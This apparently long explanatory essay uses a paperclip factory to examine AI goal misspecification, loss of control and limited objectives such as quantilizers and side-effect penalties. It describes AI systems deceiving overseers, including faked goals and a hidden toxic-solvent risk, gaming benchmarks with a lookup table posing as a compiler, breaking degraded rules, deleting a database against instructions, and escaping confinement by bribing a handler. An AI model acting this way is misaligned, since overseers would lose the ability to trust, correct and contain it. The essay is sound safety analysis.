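Since the arrival of language models, the prediction that machines would take goals literally has looked poor. If someone asks a model for the shortest possible summary of a report, it writes a sentence or two rather than returning a blank page. Models learn what people usually mean from vast amounts of writing, and developers then train them to give the answers people prefer. On SpecBench, the stronger models also came closer on average to meeting the full specification.

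When these models do go wrong, it is often not because they misunderstood the task. The coding agent that submitted a table of stored answers instead of a compiler had written a real compiler earlier in the same run, so it almost certainly understood what a compiler was.

### Goals left behind by training

Many researchers now worry less that a system will misread its instructions than that training will give it a final goal different from the one it was instructed to pursue, as could happen with the factory's proxy. Such a system might understand perfectly what the manager wanted, but it would follow her instruction only as long as doing so served its own goal.

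As Tarsney states the orthogonality thesis, training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will value human welfare or dislike having power. The paperclip maximiser then becomes a stock example of an agent with an arbitrary and possibly dangerous goal, which nobody needs to have asked for. Used this way, the example is closer to the accident in Bostrom's original story than to the legend of King Midas.

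*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) begins with the story of a company that automates its paperclip production, but concedes that we should not expect people to build something just because it is possible. It then argues that the danger also applies to goals produced by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a neural network to improve its score. By this argument, even training a model to predict the next word of a text could leave it with a dangerous goal. MIRI also bases its case on the claim that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, rather than on a badly worded order.

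The older version still appears in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), which quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that the main concern of AI systems "is to achieve whatever goal you give them". He thinks they may then derive subgoals that make them want to get rid of people. His account assumes that developers can give a system a goal, which MIRI doubts they can do reliably.

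This disagreement matters because a more careful instruction could prevent the disaster that Hinton describes, but not the one that MIRI expects. Today's language models read instructions sensibly, which is strong evidence against the literal-minded machine. It is weaker evidence against a hidden wrong goal, because a system with such a goal could also read instructions sensibly.

### Noses and boredom

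Sceptics reply that the goal a system learns may be close enough to the one its developers intended. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people's values differ, so there must be a range of acceptable values rather than a single acceptable set. The sceptics' reply therefore depends on whether training produces values within that range.

Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If a designer left out boredom, for instance, the machine's ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to leaving out the nose when drawing a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learned them from many examples might not.

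Grace acknowledges that the gap could still be large if there are too few examples, or if training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to act. In the second case, the system's real goal could be almost anything.

The comparison is also imperfect because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser would search every possible image for the one that scored highest as a face. That image might look nothing like a face, because its high score could come from an error in the scoring. In the earlier example of a million outcomes, a proxy that was right about 99% of them still gave only about a 50% chance of a safe result. Small errors in a learned goal are therefore much more dangerous in a maximiser than in a system that does roughly what its examples showed.

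### Goal-directed systems that are not maximisers

Grace also doubts that advanced systems will be maximisers, because "goal-directed" can mean several different things. A thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is goal-directed in a weak sense. A better one might also open and close the windows. Only a system at the far end of the scale would upgrade the house, buy research and build a vast mining empire to maintain that temperature. Perfect maximisation requires too much computation for any physical system, so every real system falls short of it, some by a long way.

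A household robot could run on a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It might tidy the house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in its design would push it to become more like a maximiser.

One standard argument is that intelligent systems will make their own preferences more consistent, because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit. A system that noticed this would have a reason to correct itself. Grace replies that the correction may not work. Suppose the system also values oranges and bananas equally, and it decides to value oranges the same as pears instead. It would still have the same circular preferences among apples, bananas, and pears.

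Even a true maximiser may have little reason to take over the world if its goal is short-term. For example, someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them should not spend the time earning money for better chess training.

Grace argues on economic grounds that companies want systems that can take an objective and work out the strategy themselves, but have reasons to limit how far this goes. If a maximiser is disastrous when its goal is slightly wrong, a weaker version will probably cause smaller unwelcome surprises, which customers will also dislike. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

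Part of this argument has held up better than the rest. In one future Grace described in 2022, there was little demand for agents, and most customers wanted systems like GPT and DALL-E that simply turned an input into an output. Companies now sell agents that operate computers and write whole programs. But Gray Swan's results are consistent with her view that customers also value restraint, since some of the most capable agents are among those that cheat least. Commercial pressure has produced more goal-directed systems, but there is no good evidence that any of them is a maximiser.

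Grace still expects companies to choose more goal-directedness than is good for society, because other people will bear some of the harm. The paperclip manager, for example, has strong reason to get rid of an agent that secretly overspends her budget, but much less reason to get rid of one that puts a competitor out of business.

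## Does danger depend on intelligence or on what the system is able to affect?

Each system the paperclip factory bought was more intelligent than the last and could affect more of the world. The scheduling program had 600 settings, the agent had a mailbox and a budget, and the superintelligence had access to the Earth's iron. We can't tell from this sequence whether intelligence or reach made the systems more dangerous, because both increased together.

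Four other systems help to separate the two. All of them have the same goal as before, to make as many paperclips as possible.

| System | What limits the harm | How firm the limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow program that also controls a city's power switches | It can do nothing except set machines and switches | Very firm, but it allows severe harm |
| General system that only answers questions | People decide whether to act on the answers | Firm while they check, weak once they stop |
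| General agent with wide permissions | Rules and monitoring | Only as firm as the people who maintain them |
| Superintelligence with only a text channel | Its handlers refuse to release it | Unknown |

### A paperclip program on the electricity grid

Suppose the factory shares its power supply with a city. When electricity runs short, the grid operator lets the old scheduling program decide which of 12 districts to disconnect. The program can now choose from 600 × 2¹², or about 2.5 million, combinations. Its goal does not include keeping hospitals powered, so it blacks out the hospital's district before it slows down a machine. It only needs to know how much current each district uses.

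The program is no more intelligent than before, but it can now kill people. It still has no representation of the engineers who can reconnect a district by hand, so it won't try to stop them. If they lock the hospital's switch in the "on" position, the program chooses from the remaining half of the combinations. But until then, nothing protects the patients, and the failure could spread to other systems, as it did in the flash crash.

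*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) suggests managing this kind of risk through three things outside the AI system. The *deployment context* is the system's job and the setting in which it does it. Transcribing old documents for an army is low-stakes, for example, but selecting its targets is not. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection. *Permissions* are the actions it has authority to take. A system might be able to open a social media site but have no permission to post there. The grid operator changed all three when it gave the system control of the switches.

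Stix and colleagues chose these factors partly because researchers disagree about which abilities would let a system escape control, and how strong those abilities would have to be. An operator can already list a system's permissions, which is a good practical reason to start with what the system can affect. But this isn't evidence that intelligence matters less.

### Answers that people act on

Now suppose the manager asks a general system how to make more paperclips. The system has no mailbox or budget and can only print an answer, so it can cause harm only through someone who reads the answer.

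The system may still have a reason to mislead the manager, depending on how its developers score it. Suppose a new production line would raise output from 2 million clips a month to 3 million but expose workers to a toxic solvent. The manager is less likely to approve the line if she knows about the solvent.

| Answer | Chance that she approves | Average output | Output if she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
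| Mentions the solvent | 40% | 2.4 million | 3 million |
| Leaves it out | 80% | 2.8 million | 3 million |

A system scored on average output does better by not mentioning the solvent. If developers instead score it on the output that would follow if the person it advises took the advice, it gains nothing by hiding the danger. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) recommends the second score for advisers, but warns that competition may still favour systems whose answers are appealing for bad reasons.

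Predictions can also change what they predict. If the system forecasts a wire shortage, factories may stock up and cause one, but if it forecasts no shortage, they may buy as usual and there will be enough. Both forecasts could turn out accurate, so a system scored only on accuracy might choose either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the system predict what would happen in a simulated world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. This is part of the paper's research plan for a "Scientist AI", which would explain events and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals.

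Neither remedy helps much if people follow the answers without thinking. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* (2026) describes an interview in which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. If a company always takes a system's advice, the system can affect nearly everything the company can, even if it deceives no one and has no goals. Uuk and colleagues call this "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate decisions because they trust the system or face competition, until the decisions become too complex to oversee.

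### Services instead of an agent

Drexler thinks superhuman ability could arrive entirely as services like these. In the factory, one service might design a better wire cutter, another predict the price of steel, and a third draft contracts. Each could outperform every human at its task and stop once it had delivered the result. Other services could develop new ones, so the collection would eventually cover almost any task. The collection as a whole would be generally intelligent, but no single service would need an open-ended goal.

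In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a superhuman translation program that might handle puns across several languages better than any native speaker but would still only translate. Such a program is different from a confined superintelligence that would try to get out. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that only an agent needs to be trapped in a box.

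Drexler does not claim that services are harmless. They could help criminals, make products more addictive, and make dangerous agents easier to build. According to Alexander, Drexler expects someone to build such an agent eventually, and hopes people will by then have superhuman services to help detect and contain it.

The usual reply is that people want agents. A manager who uses an answering system has to ask what to do next, do it, report the result and ask again. She might get through 20 rounds a day, while a short program that sends the answers straight to the machines could get through thousands. That program would turn the answering system into an agent without making it any more intelligent. Alexander expected pressure to build agents because they are more effective. He also wondered whether thinking can be fully separated from agency, since a good thinker has to choose which books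 to read and which part of a problem to tackle first.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler conceded that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that someone would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is more valuable than an equally capable set of task-focused systems. The agent may be no more valuable to society as a whole, but an owner who wants a system to earn money without supervision has a reason to prefer it.

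Companies now sell agents, but this doesn't refute Drexler, whose model always included agents with limited tasks. A coding agent that stops when the program works is a service in his sense, while an agent that runs a factory indefinitely is much closer to what he hoped people would avoid.

### How well rules restrain an agent

If the factory's agent also gets access to the company's bank account and the authority to hire contractors, hardly anything physically prevents it from doing harm. It is constrained instead by rules, such as a spending limit and an instruction to ask before signing a contract.

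*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a test of how much such rules matter. Over 1,800 runs, the researchers varied the pressure on agents to reach a goal, the state of the rules, and the opportunity to do something unsafe. Agents went out of bounds only when the rules had degraded and an unsafe action was available. An available action was required almost by definition, because the study counted only effects outside the agent.

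A more informative test in the original study, *The Missing Boundary* (2026), used five models in ten ordinary kinds of work and kept the task, tools, pressure and opportunity to act unsafely the same. The agents went out of bounds in none of the 250 runs where the original limits remained fully available to them, but in 62% of another 250 where the limits had degraded. The agents had no malicious instructions and could have finished the work in an approved way.

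The agents could affect the same things in both conditions, so that alone cannot explain what they did. The result is encouraging for anyone who writes clear rules and keeps them visible to the agents. But even if the runs were independent, a true failure rate of 1% could still produce no failures in 250 runs, and a company that ran its agents 10,000 times a day would then have about 100 failures a day. A paperclip maximiser would also be a harder case, because it would remember the rules and still break them whenever that produced more clips.

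The manager could approve every action herself, but if the agent takes 500 actions a day and each needs a minute's thought, reviewing them would take her more than eight hours a day. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor expect that people who must approve everything will usually end up approving actions without properly checking them, or lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer other methods from engineering and computer security, such as giving a system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

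Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets to reward this kind of caution, with regulation where markets fail. They point out that Waymo, which has a strong reputation for safety, has outlasted the self-driving projects of Cruise and Uber, whose reputations were worse. But car crashes are public, and the company usually gets the blame. Other harms are easier to ignore, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies neglect safety when other people suffer the consequences.

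The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress, and its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to adopt specialised software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Yet 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that competition may push organisations to spend less on safeguards such as limits on permissions.

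### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The grid program lacks generality and the answering system lacks autonomy. The factory's agent has both, so it would reach the dangerous combination if it also became superhumanly intelligent. Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI", which may be very capable but lacks at least one of the three properties. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, and offer protection from that liability to developers of more limited systems.

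Aguirre's three properties do not include a system's reach. He would still class the grid program as a tool even if it could black out a hospital, although he accepts that tools need careful management and thinks people can govern the risks. He puts systems with all three properties in a different class because he expects them to gain reach, either because people will grant them power or because they will take it.

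### A superintelligence with only a text channel

A superintelligence on an isolated computer is the hardest test of whether intelligence can expand what a system is able to affect. It can't open a valve or send an email, and its handlers see only text. Bostrom thinks it might persuade them to release it and might then gain a decisive strategic advantage.

In 2003 he cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AI Box Experiment" as preliminary experimental evidence. Yudkowsky played the confined AI and tried to talk a volunteer into letting him out. He won his first two games but did not publish the conversations. The results suggest that a clever person can win such a game, but the volunteers knew that giving in would not release a real AI.

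The chance of release also depends on how often people talk to the system. If each conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in release, the chance of release within 1,000 conversations is 63%. Suppose instead that two handlers must agree to release it, and each independently gives in once in 1,000 conversations. The chance over 1,000 conversations then falls to 0.1%. But an argument that convinces one handler may well convince the other, so the real benefit would be smaller. The handlers could stop talking to the system, but then they could not use it.

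Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They argue that existing tests provide little evidence about this, because some only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others involved small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would make willingly.

AI Futures Project sees no reason for persuasion to stop at the human level. Someone who had met only the people in one village would probably underestimate how charismatic the world's most charismatic person could be. This is a good reason to think the limit lies above the best persuaders we know of, but we can't infer from it how far above.

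A confined superintelligence may not need to persuade anyone to act against their self-interest. It could offer a handler a real cure for a sick child, or a fortune, in exchange for an internet connection. The handler might see this as a good bargain even if accepting it would be disastrous for humanity. Restricting the system to a text channel could therefore fail to contain it even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are hard to persuade against their self-interest.

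They argue more broadly that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but technology has made them vastly more powerful. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, as it is commonly defined, then Stalin was the most intelligent person ever. Stalin's power depended on millions of people carrying out his orders.

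AI Futures Project replies by comparing Mozart with a tree shrew. Two human geniuses may be hard to rank, but the gap in intelligence between Mozart and the shrew is real, and nobody could predict what either would do without knowing about it. The two arguments are compatible. Tools explain why modern people can do more than their ancestors, but a tree shrew couldn't use the same tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may keep getting more capable, and want to prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. AI Futures Project thinks this may work while systems are close to human level, but not against a hostile superintelligence. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state must also ensure its own staff are loyal. For the same reason, AI Futures Project wants to give a superintelligence good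 goals before anyone has to rely on confining it.

### Three grades of lost control

Stix and colleagues sort AI failures into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, a scale that can be used to compare how badly these systems could fail. The scale combines the severity of the harm with its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, 12 of which were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage.

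The upper limit for a deviation is about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. Examples include a coding system that deleted a company's database against instructions, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked for the cheapest option. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, and the other four, which end in human extinction, are strict.

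Stix and colleagues do not treat deviation as true loss of control. Applied to the four paperclip systems, their definitions suggest these grades:

| System | Likely grade of a failure | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Grid program | Deviation if the blackout is short, possibly bounded if it is long | More districts or slower repairs |
| Answering system | Deviation | Many organisations acting on the same bad answer |
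| Agent with wide permissions | Deviation in an office, bounded in critical infrastructure | Gaining further permissions |
| Confined superintelligence | Possibly none while confined, strict if it escapes and nobody can stop it | Release by a handler |

If a blackout cost 5 million people $100 each per day, it would pass the $1.4 billion threshold on the third day. But a blackout in a financial centre might cost more than that in an hour and end as soon as an engineer closed a switch. The scheme has no obvious place for an event that is both severe and easy to stop. Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show an event that is high on one and low on the other.

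The scale can also mislead because it is logarithmic. The $1.4 billion threshold is at 62 out of 100 and extinction, set at $550 trillion, is at 100, although $550 trillion is about 390,000 times $1.4 billion.

A single grade for the confined superintelligence hides the chance that it gets out, which accounts for nearly all the risk. The system might do no harm for years and then cause a catastrophe in one step. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems might manipulate people into giving them more affordances and permissions, so restricting these may not work in the long run. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something set it off. Either a bad goal or an ordinary malfunction could do this, so they think the danger would remain even if developers learned to give AI exactly the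 goals they intended.

### What the three labels still tell us

The labels "narrow", "general" and "superintelligent" are a poor guide to how much harm a system can do now. The narrow program on the grid can already kill people, while the general system that answers the manager's questions probably can't. The labels are more useful for predicting how long a list of what the system can affect will stay accurate.

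An engineer can list everything the grid program is able to affect, including its machine settings and 12 switches, and the list will stay correct unless somebody rewires something. A list for a general agent has to include whatever other people might do at its request, so it can grow with every new contact. A list for a superintelligence would include only the methods people had thought of, and could miss others that the system might find.

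Intelligence also affects how much a system can do with the same access. Stockfish could do nothing with an email account, but the factory's agent could use one to get a safety guard removed. If Bostrom is right about persuasion, a superintelligence might need no other access. An annual check of permissions could therefore be enough for the grid program, but the agent might open a new account soon after the check.

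## Can an objective be limited so that it stays safe as capability grows?

The paperclip manager could order one million clips and tell the system to stop, instead of asking for as many as possible. The old scheduling program would stop there, but Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that a maximiser might not. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the relevant chapter, quotes his reason, which is that a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed to achieve its goal".

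Suppose the system scores 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. After the first count, it is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises its expected score by 0.0009 and the second by 0.00009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, and stopping gains nothing, so the system has a reason to keep counting. It also has a reason to build better sensors, guard the warehouse and make spare clips in case some are faulty. A smaller order doesn't help, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the same chapter, makes the same argument with ten paperclips.

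A penalty for effort would end the counting. If the goal subtracts 0.00001 for each recount, the system stops after two, because the penalty for a third would exceed the gain. People stop counting for much the same reason, since they have other things to do. But the penalty has to cover every resource the system might use. If it covers only the factory's electricity, the system can keep recounting on somebody else's computers without penalty.

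The manager could also ask for 99% certainty instead of complete certainty. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* objects that the system could never be fully certain that it was 99% certain. This objection is less convincing, because a program can usually read its own estimate and stop when it is high enough.

A deadline works better. If the order is for a million clips by midnight, nothing that happens after midnight can change the result, so the system has no reason to keep counting. Before midnight, though, it has a reason to use anything it can get to make success more likely. The scheduling program can do little in a day except change speeds and wire lengths. The superintelligence MIRI describes, which thinks 10,000 times as fast as people, could do about 27 years' worth of thinking in the same day.

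### Plans that are good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan it expects to reach a set threshold, and doesn't look for the best one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post by Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent with a target of nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure it has made ten, its expected total is nine, so it has no reason to recount them.

Armstrong objects that the agent could also reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser, which can expect at least as many clips as a satisficer in the same position. If working out a good plan is hard and rewriting its own code is easy, rewriting the code is the simpler solution. Building a separate maximiser would also work.

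One of Armstrong's readers invented a game show in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its target, which is again an expected total of nine clips. If the agent loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it can take nine clips or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would take the nine, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse them and get ten, so it expects nine. Another reader pointed out that an agent that chose its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself.

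The title of the post is therefore too strong for most situations. Becoming a maximiser is only one of the plans a satisficer would accept, and which one it carries out depends on how it chooses among them. But the threshold gives it no reason to prefer buying a second wire cutter to releasing a maximiser. This doesn't matter for the scheduling program, because none of its 600 settings builds anything, but an agent with a mailbox and a budget could set up another agent in an afternoon.

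"Good enough" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the expected number of clips or the actual number. A gamble that yields 10¹⁰¹ clips with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and otherwise none, has an expected yield of ten. Armstrong's agent would accept this gamble even though the agent will almost certainly end up with no clips. A designer could avoid this by capping the value of each outcome at nine clips, which makes the gamble nearly worthless. But an agent that maximises a capped score is still a maximiser with a limited order, so it has the same reason to keep counting.

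### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise version of "good enough". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her method, which she calls quantilization. In the factory it would work like this:

1. Find a source of plans that is safe on average, such as the plans that experienced factory managers would propose, weighted by how likely they are to propose each one.
2. Rank the plans by how many paperclips they should produce.
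3. Keep only the best fraction, *q*.
4. Pick one of these at random, using the managers' weights.

If *q* is 100%, the system imitates the managers. As *q* shrinks, it behaves more and more like a maximiser that can choose only from plans the managers might have proposed.

Discarding the other plans makes each remaining plan more likely, but by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If *D*(*a*) is the probability that the managers choose plan *a*, the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying by the harm each plan does and adding up the results gives Taylor's guarantee:

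expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the source

This holds even if the most harmful plan has the highest score. Suppose the managers' plans would produce between 1 million and 3 million clips a month, with every amount equally likely, and each clip earns 2 cents. One plan in 10,000 would start a fire that costs $10 million, and that plan scores highest.

| Plans kept (*q*) | Average output | Chance of a fire | Expected cost of fire | Expected profit |
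|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 million | 0.01% | $1,000 | $39,000 |
| 10% | 2.9 million | 0.1% | $10,000 | $48,000 |
| 1% | 2.99 million | 1% | $100,000 | −$40,200 |
| 0.01% | 3.0 million | 100% | $10 million | −$9.94 million |

Keeping the top 10% produces more clips than copying the managers. Keeping a smaller share adds hardly any clips but a lot of risk. According to MIRI, no other strategy does better under the same kind of limit on harm.

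Using a quantilizer also partly addresses Armstrong's objection. If the managers would release a maximiser in one plan out of a million, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of plans will do so at most once in 10,000 choices. This limit was more reassuring in 2015 than it is today, because companies now routinely set up AI agents.

### Where the guarantee weakens

To choose 10% in the table, the manager must know roughly how often her staff's plans start fires and how expensive those fires are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted source would come from and how anyone would estimate its errors. It warns that lowering *q* will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep using the method when it improves itself or builds a successor.

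The choice of source can remove the benefit entirely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the kind of argument Turner made about shutdown to quantilizers whose source gives every option the same probability. Seizing resources would be unusual under a source based on factory managers, but not under a uniform one.

MIRI concedes that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose a disaster happens only if a particular strange action is taken on five consecutive days, and a human manager has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking it on any given day. The chance that the manager takes it on all five days is 10⁻¹⁵. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of the manager's possible actions each day could take it with a probability of 10% a day. The chance of disaster would then be 1 in 100,000, or 10 billion times the manager's.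 Choosing a plan for all five days at once would limit the increase to a factor of 100, but the system would gain less on each day.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. Quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result if the score mainly misses harms, but it may lose very large benefits if the score can miss those too. For example, the managers' plans might be safe on average only because a few of them include repairing the sprinklers, which produces no paperclips. When the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitation keeps a guarantee.

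Carey also tested the method in three small games, using recordings of human play as the source. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right, so a system trained to maximise that score sat on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In Hopper, a simulated robot earned points for leaning forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely.

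Quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the intended goal in all three games. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper they did clearly better than imitation, but only when *q* was 1%. The guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, so the theory was a poor predictor of where the method would help most. This may be partly because the trained networks only approximated a quantilizer.

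An easy way to approximate this with a language model is to ask for 100 plans and use the one with the highest score. Any given plan is then at most 100 times as likely to be used as it would be if the model gave only one answer. But this offers little protection if the model often proposes exploits. The software that chose a lookup table over a real compiler on SpecBench was also selecting high-scoring attempts from a large number of attempts.

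### Penalties for side effects

Bostrom mentions one exception to his argument about the million paperclips. A system might stop if its goal also penalised plans with excessively wide effects on the world. The usual way to write such a goal is

score = reward for the task − *β* × distance from the baseline

The baseline is what the world would have been like if the system had done nothing, and *β* sets how heavily a change from it is penalized. The designer doesn't have to list everything she cares about, because a system that poisons a river or buys up all the steel moves the world far from the baseline and loses points for it.

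*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes one way this can fail, called offsetting. Suppose filling the order earns 100 points, and a warehouse full of new clips is 30 points away from the baseline. The system scores 70 if it leaves the clips there. If it collects the reward and then melts the clips back into wire, the world ends up only 5 points from the baseline, so the system scores 95 but the manager gets no paperclips.

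A common fix is to compare each action with doing nothing at *that* step, starting from the current state of the world. Melting the clips then counts as a new change and is penalized, but so is cleaning up. If the system has lit a furnace, doing nothing means letting it burn, so the penalty discourages the system from turning it off. Both baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a system already controlling a moving vehicle. Where small disturbances grow into large ones, almost any action can look like a big change, so the system may do nothing.

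*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one team, some of which could harm another, absent team. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also made the agents less helpful. They granted 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. Telling the agents which of their earlier edits had broken something seemed to work differently, since they could keep granting favours and choose safer ways to do them.

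The measure of distance is one more proxy, and a superintelligence might find changes that the measure doesn't capture, or stop people from doing anything that would move the world away from the baseline.

### Goldilocks' Law

A designer can instead penalise a system for departing from its own starting *behaviour*. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, whose first theorem puts a minimum on the information in a safe goal, also prove a more hopeful result about this kind of limit. In their Theorem 3, the agent chooses a probability distribution *P* over policies to maximise

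*λ* × (expected proxy score) − *D*(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

*P*₀ is the starting distribution, spread evenly over the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. *D* is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far *P* has moved from *P*₀. *λ* is the optimisation pressure. When *λ* is near zero, the agent barely changes its behaviour, and as *λ* grows, the agent approaches a maximiser. Ortega and Braun had derived a similar formula in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) by penalising an agent for the effort of making a decision.

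The best *P* gives each policy a probability proportional to its starting probability times *e*^(*λ* × proxy score). Suppose 90% of the starting policies do nothing useful, with a proxy score and a true value of 0. Almost all the rest are helpful, with 1 on both measures. One in a million is a catastrophic exploit, with a proxy score of 2 and a true value of −1,000.

| Pressure (*λ*) | Average proxy score | Chance of catastrophe | Average true value |
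|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0001% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.0006% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.014% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.14% | −0.46 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 18% | −180 |

The true value is highest near the middle, which is why Marklund and colleagues call the theorem "Goldilocks' Law". It applies even to very crude proxies. However few bits of information about her values the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit, paired with some *λ* above zero, will do better on average than the best uninformed policy. This requires only that some of the starting policies might turn out to be better than others.

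The theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy and a suitable *λ* exist together. It doesn't show how to find them or how large the improvement will be, and the proxy she already has might do harm at every setting. In the example, she gets no warning from the proxy score, which rises all the way down the table. Testing may not reveal the danger either, because 100 trial runs at *λ* = 5 have an 87% chance of including no catastrophe, in which case the system looks better than it did at *λ* = 3.

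The right setting can also change as the system improves. If a more capable system found an exploit with a proxy score of 4 instead of 2, the chance of catastrophe at *λ* = 3 would rise from 0.014% to 5.3%, and the average true value would fall from 0.55 to −52. A quantilizer that kept the top 5% of the same starting policies would choose the exploit one time in 50,000, however high the exploit scored.

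### Staying close to the base model

AI companies already use limits of this kind. During reinforcement learning, they often penalise a language model for moving away from the base model, the pretrained version that has learned mainly to predict text. They may also stop training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as ways to limit how much the agent learns about its environment.

The theorem describes language models only loosely. Its starting agent has no knowledge and is therefore harmless, whereas a base model has been trained on a great deal of text and can already write a persuasive email. A trained model with fixed parameters also isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models are safe.

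A small penalty may also allow a large change over a long task. If the base model would use some exploit once in a million attempts, making the exploit certain takes a divergence of only about 20 bits. In a task where the model writes 100,000 words, that is 0.0002 bits per word. A limit that prevents exploits in short answers could therefore be much too loose for a month-long project.

Pan and colleagues' simulations give some support to early stopping, since longer training on certain proxies improved the results before it made them worse. But the sudden drops they found with larger networks suggest that when to stop may be hard to predict. The evidence for language models is less direct. Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3 doesn't measure how far either model had moved from its base, so it doesn't show whether a stronger penalty on that movement would have kept R1-Zero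 honest.

### What the limits cost

None of these methods fails everywhere, but each depends on something that becomes harder to provide as a system gets more capable.

| Method | Narrow AI | General AI | Superintelligence | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order with a deadline | Works | Works if the agent can affect little before the deadline | Unsafe if a day is long enough to do great damage | Open-ended work |
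| Satisficing | Works | Depends on which acceptable plan it picks | Little protection | Results above the threshold |
| Quantilizing | Works, though imitation may do better | Works for single decisions, less well for long series | Limits harm only if the source is very safe | Plans that people would hardly ever propose |
| Side-effect penalty | Works if engineers can measure the effects | Reduces harm but doesn't eliminate it | Needs a measure with no exploitable gaps | Some helpful actions |
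| Staying close to a starting point | Engineers can find the right strength by trial | The right strength may change with each model and task | The first bad setting could be fatal | Abilities far from the starting behaviour |

For the paperclip factory, the loss is small. A system that picks from the best 10% of what experienced managers might propose already makes 2.9 million clips a month out of a possible 3 million.

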